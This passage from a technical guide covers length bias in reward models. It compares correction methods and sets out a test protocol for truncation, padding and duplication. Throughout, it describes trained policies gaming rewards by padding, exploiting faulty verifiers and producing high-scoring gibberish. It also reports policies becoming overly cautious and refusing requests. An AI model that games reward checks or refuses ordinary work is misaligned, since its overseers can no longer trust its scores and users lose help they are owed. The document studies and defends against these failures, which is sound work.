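With a penalty of λ per 100 tokens, the ranking reverses once λ exceeds the difference in score divided by the difference in length in hundreds of tokens, which is 1.0 / 2.5 = 0.4. But a smaller λ may still let padding raise the score. If a plain answer of 200 tokens scores 2.1 and a padded version of 300 tokens scores 2.6, λ has to exceed 0.5 before the plain answer ranks higher. No single value ranks both pairs correctly, because λ would have to be below 0.4 for the first pair and above 0.5 for the second.

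A value of λ that suits one reward model may be far too strong for another, because their scores have different scales. On RewardBench 2, Fein and colleagues measured an average score gap between chosen and rejected responses of 10.68 points for Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Qwen model and 2.81 for Ai2's model. With λ = 1, a chosen response with an average lead would lose that lead if it were 1,068 tokens longer than the rejected one under the first model, but only 281 tokens longer under the second.

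The straight line also fits some models poorly. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the levelling-off described earlier began at about 100 tokens. If the first 100 tokens add 1 point and later tokens add nothing, a penalty of 1 point per 100 tokens subtracts 10 points from a 1,000-token response whose score was inflated by 1 point.

### Separate heads for length and quality

ODIN, a method from Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), gives the reward model two scoring heads that share an underlying language model. Training pushes one head's output to correlate with length and the other's not to. The developers then discard the length head and keep the quality head.

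Training a reward head so that its scores don't correlate with length assumes that length and quality can be separated. Complete recipes, for example, tend to be longer, so the scores of a head that rewards completeness will correlate with length. Training can remove that correlation only by making the head give less credit for completeness or by adding some other preference for short text. Even then, length can influence the scores, as in the earlier example of five responses with zero correlation.

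Studies disagree about whether ODIN improves reward model accuracy and whether it produces better policies. When Bu and colleagues trained it on WebGPT, its accuracy was 57.9%, compared with 62.2% for an ordinary reward model. On Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, Zhao and colleagues found that accuracy barely changed with a Qwen model and rose from 66.4% to 67.8% with a Gemma model. According to Lamparth and colleagues, ODIN's developers found that policies trained with it outscored ordinary ones when their responses were equally long. Bu and colleagues found no advantage, but they compared policies at the same training step, when the ODIN policy's responses averaged 206 tokens and the ordinary policy's averaged 261.

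### Following the trend in the scores

Post-hoc calibration, from Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), corrects a reward model's scores without retraining it. For each response, it estimates the usual score at that length by fitting a line to the scores of responses of similar length, then subtracts the estimate. Suppose 300-token responses usually score 2.0 and 600-token responses usually score 3.0. A 300-token response that scored 2.4 drops to 0.4 and a 600-token response that scored 3.1 drops to 0.1, so the shorter response now ranks higher.

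The method fits the trend of reward against length locally, so the trend doesn't have to be a straight line. But it assumes that responses of different lengths are equally good on average. If longer responses are better on average, it subtracts that advantage along with the bias.

Subtracting a length trend fitted across many prompts can also increase the effect of length within each prompt. In the earlier example of an easy and a hard prompt, scores fell by 1 point per 100 tokens for both prompts, but a straight line fitted to all six responses rises by about 0.35 points per 100 tokens. After subtracting that line, scores for each prompt would fall by about 1.35 points per 100 tokens instead of 1.

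Lamparth and colleagues report that, in its original tests, the method raised accuracy on RewardBench by an average of 2.93 points across 33 reward models. Policies trained with direct preference optimisation on the calibrated scores also did better than those trained on the original scores. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general instructions, they gained 7 to 9.5 points in length-controlled win rate, which adjusts statistically for differences in length.

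Bias Fitting, the method of Zhao and colleagues, learns a curve and uses it to retrain the reward model. It has three stages:

1. Train an ordinary reward model, including whatever length bias it learns from the data.
2. Train a small network f to predict the reward model's score from length alone.
3. Continue training the reward model on preferences, with an added term |ρ(r, f(length))| that penalizes correlation between its scores and the network's predictions.

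In the third stage, the two models alternate training every eight steps so that the curve adjusts as the reward model changes. The researchers compared the result with a fixed penalty and ODIN, and the table gives their results for Qwen2.5-7B. The last two columns are for the best of eight responses, with win rates measured against the policy before selection.

| Reward model | Accuracy when the longer response was preferred | Accuracy when the shorter one was preferred | Length-controlled win rate | Average tokens |
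|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.7% | 56.9% | 68.3% | 148 |
| Fixed penalty | 79.8% | 59.0% | 69.2% | 144 |
| ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | 71.4% | 115 |
| Bias Fitting | 73.6% | 65.7% | 72.6% | 125 |

Bias Fitting brought the two accuracies closest together, and its overall accuracy was 69.8%, compared with 70.1% for the ordinary model. Policies trained with its preference labels also scored higher on the benchmarks MT-Bench and IFEval, which suggests that the correction didn't just make responses shorter.

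The differences in win rate are harder to interpret because the paper gives no confidence intervals and the adjustment for length is imperfect. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study in which one model's length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29% when only the requested length changed. The 4.3-point advantage of Bias Fitting over the ordinary model is smaller than that 6-point range.

The fitted curve depends only on length, so Bias Fitting applies the same correction to all responses of a given length, whatever the prompt. The curve predicts the same score for a 300-token answer to "What is the capital of France?" and a 300-token explanation of photosynthesis.

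### Letting the prompt decide

Bu and colleagues keep ODIN's length head and add a third head that reads the prompt and decides how much length should count. The final score is

r(x, y) = q(x, y) + w(x) × l(x, y),

where q is the quality score, l is the length score and w is the weight for prompt x. Suppose a detailed answer has a quality score of 1.0 and a length score of 2.0, while a brief one has 1.5 and 0.5. With a weight of 0.5, the detailed answer wins by 2.0 to 1.75. With a weight of 0.1, the brief one wins by 1.55 to 1.2.

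Bu and colleagues compared this method with ODIN and with balancing the training data so that it no longer favored longer responses. They trained a policy on each reward model and had GPT-4o compare its responses with those of a policy trained on the ordinary reward model. Some of these comparisons were ties.

| Reward model | Errors when the longer response was preferred | Errors when the shorter one was preferred | Policy's average tokens | Policy's wins / losses |
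|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19% | 64% | 261 | |
| Balanced data | 44% | 37% | 125 | 25% / 45% |
| ODIN | 45% | 39% | 206 | 28% / 31% |
| Adaptive | 30% | 47% | 228 | 37% / 28% |

Uniform corrections did the most harm on prompts where people had preferred the longer response. On those prompts, the policy trained with balanced data won 20% of comparisons and lost 56%, ODIN's policy won 26% and lost 40%, and the adaptive policy won 40% and lost 30%. Before reinforcement learning, the model's responses averaged 198 tokens, and the balanced policy's responses were shorter than that.

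The adaptive reward model had the highest overall accuracy, at 63.2%, but this is only one percentage point above the ordinary model. Its scores had almost no overall correlation with length (−0.02), yet it made fewer errors when the longer response was preferred. So it still seems to favour longer responses in close comparisons, a bias that can't be seen from the overall correlation.

The method assumes that a prompt shows how long people want the answer to be, and that the preference labels reflect this well. If annotators choose padded answers to a certain kind of question, the prompt head can learn to reward padding for those questions.

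### Removing a length direction from the hidden state

Fein and colleagues edit the hidden state just before the scoring head uses it. They first collect hidden states for the wordy and short correct solutions to the GSM8K problems described earlier. They subtract the average for the short solutions from the average for the wordy ones, and scale the result to a length of one. This gives a direction p that points from short towards wordy. For any new response with hidden state h, they then use

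h − (p·h)p,

which removes the part of h that lies along p and leaves the rest unchanged.

Take the toy reward model from the first section, with a hidden state of (0.5, −1.0, 2.0), weights of (1.0, 0.5, 0.4), a constant of −0.3 and a score of 0.5. If p is (0.6, 0, 0.8), then p·h is 1.9, and the new hidden state is

(0.5, −1.0, 2.0) − 1.9 × (0.6, 0, 0.8) = (−0.64, −1.0, 0.48).

One correction for length bias removes the part of a response's hidden state h that lies along a unit vector p, which represents wordiness. For a linear scoring head with weights w, this edit changes the score by −(p·h)(w·p). It lowers the scores of wordy responses if w·p is positive, meaning that wordiness raises the score, and raises them if w·p is negative. The same procedure can therefore correct both a preference for length and a penalty on it.

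The method assumes that the model represents length mostly along one direction, and that this direction contains little useful information. The table shows results before and after the edit.

| Reward model | Wordy correct beats wrong on GSM8K | Correlation with length on RewardBench 2 | Accuracy on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 83.7% → 46.6% | 0.611 → 0.067 | 26.4% → 24.2% |
| Skywork, Qwen3-0.6B | 67.5% → 75.9% | 0.465 → 0.496 | 69.8% → 69.0% |
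| Skywork, Qwen3-8B | 71.0% → 81.4% | 0.296 → 0.305 | 85.4% → 85.4% |
| Ai2, Llama-3.1-8B | 56.2% → 75.5% | 0.369 → 0.441 | 79.8% → 77.9% |
| Skywork, Llama-3.1-8B | 67.7% → 69.8% | 0.267 → 0.305 | 89.4% → 89.5% |

The edit removed nearly all of the correlation between the DeBERTa model's scores and length, but the scores had depended on little else. Afterward, the model ranked correct solutions above wrong ones less than half the time, whether they were short or wordy. Both before and after the edit, its accuracy on RewardBench 2, where most tasks involve picking the best of four responses, was close to the 25% expected from guessing.

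The four newer models had been overcorrected, and the edit reduced their penalty for wordy solutions. Their correlation with length rose, and the rise was significant for the Ai2 model. A team that judged corrections by how close they brought this correlation to zero would count the edit as a failure on all four models.

Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues tested whether the loss was under 5 points, a generous margin, and the Ai2 model lost 1.9 points. Removing a single direction was not enough for every model. After the removal, a classifier could still partly distinguish wordy solutions from short ones by the hidden states of the smallest Skywork model, but it was little better than chance on the Ai2 model.

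The researchers also tested the method with best-of-N selection, using 64 responses per prompt. For AlpacaEval, they calculated a new direction from the longest and shortest responses to other prompts in the benchmark, so the results don't show that the GSM8K direction works for general instructions. The average absolute correlation between score and length within a prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04 on AlpacaEval and from 0.076 to 0.007 on GSM8K.

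The next table compares the edit with post-hoc calibration. Win rates are length-controlled and measured against responses selected with the uncorrected reward model, so 50% means no change.

| Reward model | AlpacaEval: calibration | AlpacaEval: direction removed | GSM8K: uncorrected | GSM8K: calibration | GSM8K: direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 50.4% | 54.4% | 32.8% | 32.3% | 36.4% |
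| Skywork, Qwen3-0.6B | 51.2% | 51.8% | 65.8% | 66.2% | 65.7% |
| Skywork, Qwen3-8B | 48.2% | 51.7% | 71.9% | 71.3% | 71.9% |
| Ai2, Llama-3.1-8B | 48.7% | 46.2% | 71.5% | 67.9% | 71.3% |
| Skywork, Llama-3.1-8B | 50.1% | 51.5% | 68.3% | 68.3% | 68.5% |

On AlpacaEval, removing the direction did better than calibration for four of the five models. Both methods made the Ai2 model worse, and removing the direction hurt it more. On GSM8K, removing the direction raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%, but almost all of this gain came from the DeBERTa model, so a team using a more recent reward model will probably see little improvement on such problems.

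Fein and colleagues compared their own method with a calibration method developed by others, which they ran at its standard settings. Lamparth and colleagues note that its developers had found a stronger setting that worked better on RewardBench. Tuning might have improved the calibration method's results in this comparison, or made the overcorrection worse.

### When a correction strengthens another bias

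*Reward Bias Substitution* argues that a policy can respond to a length correction by exploiting another feature that the reward model favours. Suppose a reward model gives higher scores to confident answers, and the policy's longer answers contain more expressions of doubt. Under a length penalty, removing those expressions raises the reward both by shortening the answer and by making it more confident.

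Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on scores from the Skywork Llama reward model. They subtracted λ points from the score per 100 tokens, with λ set to 0, 4 or 8, and ran each setting with four random seeds. They then tested the policies on MMLU, which is multiple-choice, and TriviaQA, which takes free-form answers. For each TriviaQA answer, the policy also stated the probability that the answer was right.

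| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average response length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |

The calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. A team that checked only length and MMLU would have considered the correction a success, even though the policy with the strongest penalty got far more trivia questions wrong. The run without a penalty had about the same accuracy and confidence as the original model, so reinforcement learning alone didn't cause the decline.

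The experiment is better evidence that the length penalty did harm than that the policy substituted confidence for length. Between λ = 0 and λ = 8, the gap between average confidence and accuracy grew from 24 to 43 points. Of that 19-point increase, 15 points came from lower accuracy and only 4 from higher confidence. The experiment didn't directly test whether the policy was responding to a reward for confidence. The penalty may simply have been too strong, with the small rise in confidence as a side effect.

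The size of the harm is also uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for TriviaQA accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 29% to 52%, and the study used one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts. Flattery, another bias that might have increased, did not change significantly, as measured by how often the policy changed its answers when a user questioned them.

Other findings make the proposed mechanism plausible. When Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers, the accuracy of five reward models fell by an average of 22.6 points. Lamparth and colleagues also cite Miao and colleagues (2025), who trained three policies with a length penalty. The policies' quality still declined late in training, and they became overly cautious and refused requests. But Miao and colleagues only gave examples of these refusals and didn't compare how often penalized and unpenalized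 policies refused.

### Why a benchmark can miss the problem

Lamparth and colleagues prove that a benchmark with a fixed set of responses can't always distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the true quality of every response is known. This is because a correction's effect depends on how features correlate in the policy's own responses.

Their proof uses a reward that adds up length, confidence and quality, with equal weights, and a policy whose responses vary in all three according to a normal distribution. Removing length from the reward changes the trained policy's average for any feature j by

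−Cov(j, length) / β,

where Cov is the covariance in the policy's responses before training and β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Suppose β is 1. If the covariance of confidence with length is −0.5, removing length from the reward raises average confidence by 0.5. If the covariance of quality with length is 0.5, it lowers average quality by 0.5.

The same correction raises quality for another policy, whose longer responses tend to be worse. The benchmark uses the same responses in both cases, so its results are also the same. This shows that benchmark results can't guarantee a good outcome, but it doesn't show how often corrections fail in practice.

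Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning. Five showed a drop in quality in at least one setting, including two where the evidence comes from the researchers' own tests. Twelve others reported better policies but didn't measure enough other features to rule out substitution. The standard is demanding because a correction counts as fully successful only if quality improves and no other unwanted feature changes. A team might reasonably accept slightly more confident answers for much greater accuracy.

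### What to test again after a correction

After correcting a reward model, the team should rerun the original length tests in both directions, to check that padding no longer raises scores and that a long correct answer still beats a short wrong one. It should also check accuracy separately on prompts where people wanted the longer response, since Bu and colleagues found the largest losses there. It should calculate correlations within prompts, since calibration lowered only the pooled correlations in the comparison described earlier.

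A correction's effect on the spread of scores also needs checking. If a correction halves every score, the rankings stay the same, but in reinforcement learning the penalty for drifting from the reference model becomes twice as strong relative to the reward. Removing the length direction from the Ai2 model reduced the average gap between chosen and rejected responses from 2.81 to 2.49. If every difference shrank by the same proportion, the drift penalty would be about 13% stronger relative to the reward.

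The remaining tests need responses from a policy that has been selected or trained with the corrected scores. Lamparth and colleagues recommend using best-of-N selection or a short training run, and measuring at least correctness, length, confidence and flattery. They also recommend repeating the test with a policy from a different model family, because the same correction can help one policy and harm another.

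If quality falls, the team can try the correction at partial strength, such as a quarter, half and three quarters. An improvement at one of these settings would suggest that the full correction was too strong. If every setting lowers quality, the correction is probably removing something useful along with length.

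## How to build and read a set of length tests

Before using a reward model, a team can check for these failures by changing a response in a known way and comparing the two scores. Each test needs inputs to compare, the expected relation between their scores, and a rule for deciding when a difference counts. The approach is easiest to see with rule-based rewards, where testers know the right output.

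### Fuzzing rule-based verifiers

A verifier is a program that checks answers by fixed rules, like the correctness checks described earlier. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) looks for faults in verifiers before training starts. The method has five stages:

1. Write tasks with known correct answers.
2. Generate responses with particular kinds of mistakes.
3. Run each response through a verifier with deliberate faults and through a stricter one.
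4. Save a record for every response and verifier.
5. Calculate error rates from those records alone.

The most important responses are wrong ones that the faulty verifier accepts and the strict one rejects, because a policy could learn to write them. One faulty verifier took the first number in a maths response as its answer and accepted 83% of wrong responses. Another checked only that tool calls (structured commands to other software) had the required fields, and accepted 87% of wrong calls. A third accepted programs that passed a few visible tests or merely printed the expected text, including 56% of wrong programs. The strict versions of these verifiers accepted no wrong responses.

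Ray planted these faults and wrote cases to trigger them, so the rates don't show how common such faults are in practice. Requiring a marked final answer reduced the maths verifier's errors on 120 wrong responses from 100 to 28. Adding a check for contradictory answers fixed none of the remaining errors, and stricter number matching fixed them all. Adding repairs one at a time shows what each contributes beyond the earlier ones, so the contradiction check might have helped if it had come first.

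Ray also tested existing open-source tools. The maths checker math-verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong responses, all of which mentioned the right value without presenting it in the required form. The data checker jsonschema accepted none of 80 wrong tool calls, but the records show that it couldn't parse any of them.

A length test can mislead in the same way when truncation removes the filler. Ray's separate record for every case and the practice of repairing one fault at a time therefore carry over well to reward models. The strict reference verifier doesn't, because nobody knows exactly what score a letter of condolence, for example, should get.

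### Testing without a known score

Testers can still say that pasting a second copy of the letter below the first shouldn't raise its score. Checking relations of this kind is called metamorphic testing, and Ludwick and Hsiao (2026), in *SANE*, use it to test LLM judges. One of their tests adds belittling language to a neutral text and requires a toxicity judge's scores to satisfy

s(with the insult) ≥ s(original) − ε,

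where ε is a tolerance for random variation.

How a score should change as a response gets longer depends on what the score is meant to measure. Ludwick and Hsiao point out that relevant extra detail should lower a score for concision but may raise one for coverage. A general reward model has to weigh both, so no single rule applies to every longer response.

A change can also make a response slightly worse and so justify a lower score. Wu and colleagues give the example of putting quotation marks around an answer, which keeps its meaning but could make its style worse, so they compare rankings instead of raw scores.

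Ludwick and Hsiao check each test against three conditions: the relation must fit the purpose of the score, the new text must make the intended change, and the relation must hold for that text. In their experiment, 81% of the test ideas met the first condition. Of the cases written for those ideas, 71% met the second, and 99% of those also met the third. Overall, about 57% of cases met all three conditions.

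The figure was 61% for another tool, described in *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026). GPT-5.2 decided which cases were valid, so both figures are approximate. Still, teams that use a language model to write their tests should expect to discard many of them.

Simple edits made by a program are more reliable. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) removes sentences from the end of a good response or adds repeated ones, so the original should be better than the edited version. Removing sentences can fail as a test if the response had a rambling ending, so it works best when the last sentences contain something the user needs.

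### The tests

The table uses the earlier example of a 2,048-token scoring limit and a 300-token prompt, which leaves 1,748 tokens for the response, including EOS.

| Test | Inputs | Expected relation | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around the limit | Nearly identical responses of 1,747, 1,748 and 1,749 tokens, including EOS | Scores within ε of each other, or a clear rejection at 1,749 | The software changes the input at the limit |
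| Replaced ending | A 3,000-token response, and a copy with a serious error after token 1,748 | The copy scores lower by more than ε | The model didn't receive the ending or gave the error little weight |
| Missing ending | A response and its first half, both with EOS | The complete response scores higher by more than ε | The model doesn't penalize missing content |
| Missing EOS | A complete response with and without EOS | Scores within ε of each other | Losing EOS to truncation will distort the score |
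| Duplication | An answer alone, and with one, two and four added copies | No added copy raises the score by more than ε | A policy could earn more by repeating itself |
| Filler | An answer alone, with filler before it, and with filler after it | Neither padded version scores higher by more than ε | A policy could earn more by padding |
| Matched pairs, lengthened | Short responses and wordier versions of equal quality | The longer version wins about half the time | The model favours or penalizes length |
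| Matched pairs, compressed | Long responses and shorter versions of equal quality | The longer version wins about half the time | The model favours or penalizes length |
| Overcorrection | A short correct answer, a long correct one and a short wrong one | Both correct answers beat the wrong one equally often | If the long one wins less often, the model penalizes length too strongly |

For the first test, a tester can keep the wording identical by scoring one response under three limits: one token above the total length, equal to it, and one token below it. At the lowest limit, truncation from the end removes only the EOS token, so any change in score beyond noise comes from losing it. The tester should also run the test at the real limit, because another part of the software may have a separate limit.

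The duplication test needs fairly short answers. An answer with four added copies is five times its original length, so it fits within 1,748 tokens only if the original has 349 tokens or fewer. It helps to try different numbers of copies, because adding just one may have no visible effect.

### Replacing the ending

The replaced-ending test checks directly whether a model scores text beyond the limit. Suppose a 3,000-token answer about a medicine ends with the correct dose. The tester replaces that ending with one of the same length that recommends ten times the correct dose. The new text should start a few tokens after the expected cut, since an edit can change how the tokenizer splits neighboring words.

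An unchanged score shows that the ending had no effect, but the token log is needed to explain why.

| Change in score | Did the ending reach the model? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | The software cut the ending |
| None | Yes | The model gave the error little weight |
| Lower | Yes | The test passed |
| Higher or lower | No | The change is noise, or the log is wrong |

The tester should also put the wrong dose in a response that fits within the limit. If the error lowers the score there but not in the long response, the model can detect the error but probably didn't receive that part of the longer text.

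Software that truncates input from the start would pass this test, because it removes the prompt and keeps the ending. Replacing the prompt with an unrelated one checks for that fault. If the score barely changes, the log is again needed to check whether the prompt was cut, since some maths scorers give little weight to the question even when they receive it.

### Removing the ending and EOS separately

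Truncation often removes both the ending and the end-of-sequence (EOS) token, so testers need four versions of a response, with and without each, to separate their effects. These scores are invented to show the calculation.

| | With EOS | Without EOS |
|---|---|---|
| Complete response | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| First half | 2.2 | 0.9 |

Removing the ending alone lowers the score by 0.8, and removing EOS alone lowers it by 0.4. Removing both lowers it by 2.1, which is more than their sum. Someone who compared only the complete response with a truncated one would wrongly attribute the whole drop to the missing content.

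### Running the tests

1. Choose several hundred prompts from those the policy will receive, and collect responses from that policy.
2. Write down the tolerance, the rule for ties and the result that counts as a pass.
3. Create the altered versions and have people check a sample of them.
4. Score every version with the same formatting, tokenizer and settings as in actual use.
5. For each score, log the prompt, the test, the token count before truncation, the number of tokens that reached the model, the last token and the score.
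6. Exclude comparisons in which the software cut any text, unless the test is about truncation.
7. Count wins, losses and ties for each test, and read the worst failures.
8. After any repair, run the whole set again on new prompts.

The software should count the tokens in step 5 immediately before they enter the model, after all formatting and truncation.

How much human checking is needed depends on the kind of edit. Dev and colleagues found that short altered texts needed no corrections, but they had to correct 14 of 16 records of an agent's actions that a language model had altered to break the grading rules. For *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) had three people check 500 altered maths solutions. Adding redundant steps invalidated 3.6% of the solutions altered that way, while reordering steps invalidated 11.3%.

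Scoring takes little compute. With 15 versions of each of 500 responses, the reward model scores 7,500 texts, less than 1% of the million responses in the summarisation training described earlier. An LLM judge takes more compute, especially because it has to compare each pair in both orders. The small Qwen model that KC tested as a judge chose the same response in both orders for 67% of pairs in Hindi and only 48% in Swahili.

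### Rules to set before looking at the results

The tolerance ε should be based on repeated scores of unchanged text, since five identical copies in the Interconnects case study received scores up to 0.77 apart. A team can score 50 texts ten times each, in different batches, and set ε so that 99% of the differences between repeats fall below it. If the team chooses ε after seeing the test results, it can set ε high enough to count almost any small failure as a pass.

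The team also needs a rule for ties. Suppose a judge compares 100 answers with padded copies and chooses the original 50 times, the padded copy 10 times and neither 40 times. Its accuracy is 83% if the team ignores ties, 70% if each tie counts as half and 50% if ties count as errors. KC ignores ties when calculating accuracy but includes them in the total when calculating how often a judge prefers padding. In the tests above, a tie passes if the score shouldn't rise but fails if the score should fall.

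The size of a difference is hard to interpret because reward models use different scales. Shihab and colleagues count a score as inflated if it rises by more than 10%. This works for scores that run from 0 to 1, but not for most scoring heads. A rise from 2.0 to 2.3 is 15%, but if the model added 10 to every score, the same rise would be 2.5%. The rule also fails for negative scores, where an unchanged score of −2 would count as inflated because it is above 1.1 × −2 = −2.2. It is safer to divide the difference by the standard deviation of scores for ordinary responses to the same prompt.

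The pass rule should require evidence that any effect is small. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, used such a rule in an experiment on coding models. Before collecting data, Zhang set the largest acceptable loss of accuracy at 1.5 points and required the upper end of the estimated range for the loss to fall below that limit.

For matched pairs, a team might require the whole 95% confidence interval for the longer response's win rate to lie between 45% and 55%. With 500 pairs, the interval extends about 4.4 points either side of the result, so the model passes only if the result is between 49.4% and 50.6%. With 2,000 pairs, any result from 47.2% to 52.8% passes. If the team instead passed any model whose result did not differ significantly from 50%, the test would be easier to pass with fewer pairs.

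### A worked result

Suppose the longer of two matched responses wins in 290 of 500 pairs, or 58%. The standard error is

√(0.58 × 0.42 / 500) = 0.022,

and the 95% interval is

0.58 ± 1.96 × 0.022,

or about 54% to 62%. The model fails the 45–55% rule. If it had no preference, a result at least this far from 250 wins would occur about four times in 10,000.

This calculation assumes that the pairs are independent. If the 500 pairs came from 100 prompts, with five pairs each, the results for one prompt might all agree. If that happened for every prompt, the data would contain only 100 independent results, and the interval would be about 48% to 68%, which includes an even split. A team can account for this by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing a new set of prompts at random from the original ones, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the win rate each time.

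Results for the two directions should also be reported separately. Suppose 250 pairs came from lengthening short responses and 250 from compressing long ones. If the longer version won 165 of the first group and 125 of the second, the total would still be 290, but the win rates would be 66% and 50%. That difference suggests that lengthening added something besides length that raises the score, such as tidier formatting.

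### Why small average effects matter

The average change in score can hide large gains for some responses. Shihab and colleagues added redundant steps to maths solutions and scored them with Math-Shepherd, a process reward model. The average score fell by 0.027, but 22.4% of solutions scored more than 10% higher. Best-of-N selection favours these solutions and discards the ones that lost points.

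Picking the highest-scoring response also magnifies a small preference for length that applies to every response. Suppose scores for equally good responses follow a normal distribution, and longer ones score 0.29 standard deviations higher on average. The longer response then wins 58% of pairs, as in the worked result. If a policy writes 32 long and 32 short responses, the highest-scoring one will be long about two thirds of the time.

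Reinforcement learning can magnify the preference much more. Suppose a policy is equally likely to write two equally good responses, and the longer one scores 0.3 points higher. With a drift penalty of β = 0.1, the best policy under the formula given earlier multiplies the odds of the longer response by e^(0.3/0.1) ≈ 20, so it would produce the longer of the two about 95% of the time.

Ray tested a simple form of this search on the faulty maths verifier. The program sampled response templates, kept those with high rewards and altered them to make new ones. By the end, the average reward was 0.97, but the strict verifier accepted only 15% of the responses. Many of the templates exploited the fault, so a real policy might take longer to find it.

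### What passing can't show

A fixed set of tests covers only the inputs its writers thought of, but a policy can find others during training. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang and colleagues found that a top-ranked reward model gave random strings low scores, but a policy trained on that model's scores produced nonsense that scored higher than GPT-5's answers. Teams should therefore repeat the tests during training with the policy's latest responses.

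A high pass rate may also mean that the tests are too easy. Ludwick and Hsiao ranked 11 judge models by their pass rates on tests of faithfulness (whether a summary agrees with its source) and compared this ranking with one based on human labels. The correlation was 0.85 for their own tests and 0.10 for the fixed tests of Dev and colleagues, on which judges of quite different quality had similarly high pass rates.

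A useful check is to run the tests on two deliberately bad scorers. One returns the number of tokens in a response and should fail the duplication and filler tests. The other always returns zero, so it passes any test that only requires the score not to rise, but it should fail the replaced-ending and missing-ending tests. If either scorer passes every test, the set needs stronger tests.

Results in one language may not hold in another. The judge that KC tested preferred padded responses in 3 of 40 judgements in English (7.5%) and 10 of 40 in Hindi (25%). The judgements in each language were based on only ten original responses, so the difference could be chance.

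A failed test doesn't show how much harm training will do, either. Before training, Zhang checked a set of programming tests by finding wrong programs that passed them. The policy later earned rewards for wrong code more often on tasks with more of these programs, with a correlation of 0.80. Yet after 400 training steps, the policy trained on these tests was only 0.20 points less accurate than one trained on stronger tests. The models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, so larger models or longer training might give a different result.

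### What to do after a failure

If the reward model doesn't receive the whole response, the easiest option is to reject overlong inputs. For reinforcement learning, the team can lower the generation limit so that every response fits, for example to 1,748 tokens with 300-token prompts. The policy then can't learn to write longer answers, and the limit will cut off some responses, which need a separate scoring rule.

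Raising the scoring limit keeps long answers but takes more computing time. Doubling the number of tokens at least doubles the total work and roughly quadruples the work of comparing tokens with each other. The model may also be unreliable at the new length. *LongRM* tested simple ways of extending a model's range and found that they reduced accuracy on short texts. The team should therefore repeat both the length tests and the ordinary accuracy tests.

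Another option is to score a long response in parts. A 6,000-token response could become four parts of 1,500 tokens, each scored with the 300-token prompt. The model would process 7,200 tokens instead of 6,300, and each input would fit under the 2,048-token limit. But the model couldn't detect a contradiction between the first and last parts, and it might score the parts badly because they look like fragments.

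Averaging the parts can also reward padding, as it can with step scores. Shihab and colleagues show that if k parts have an average score of a, adding m parts with an average of b changes the overall average by

m / (k + m) × (b − a).

If four parts of a response average 0.6, adding two redundant but polished parts that score 0.9 each raises the average by 2/6 × 0.3 = 0.1. With one process reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, redundant steps raised the scores of 47.6% of solutions by more than 10%. Using the lowest score instead of the average removes the incentive to pad, but a single badly scored fragment then determines the result.

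None of these options helps if the model receives the whole response and still rewards padding or fails to lower the score for a serious error. The team then has to correct the scores, retrain the model or choose another one. *LongRM* reports that training a model with 8 billion parameters took fewer than 4 billion tokens and up to 36 hours on eight A100 GPUs (up to 288 GPU-hours), which gives a rough idea of the compute needed for retraining.

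Reliable labels for long texts are also hard to get. *LongRM* had a strong model judge responses using only the important passages of a long source, then restored the other passages for training. This works for long sources but not for long responses, because removing part of a response changes what the model is judging.

Retraining can make a model more consistent without making it more accurate. With the paraphrase training described earlier, Wu and colleagues narrowed the gap in accuracy between unaltered and altered safety questions from 9.2 to 5.8 points. But accuracy fell on both sets, from 75.3% to 73.1% on the altered questions and by more on the unaltered ones, so a team that looked only at the gap would have counted this as an improvement.
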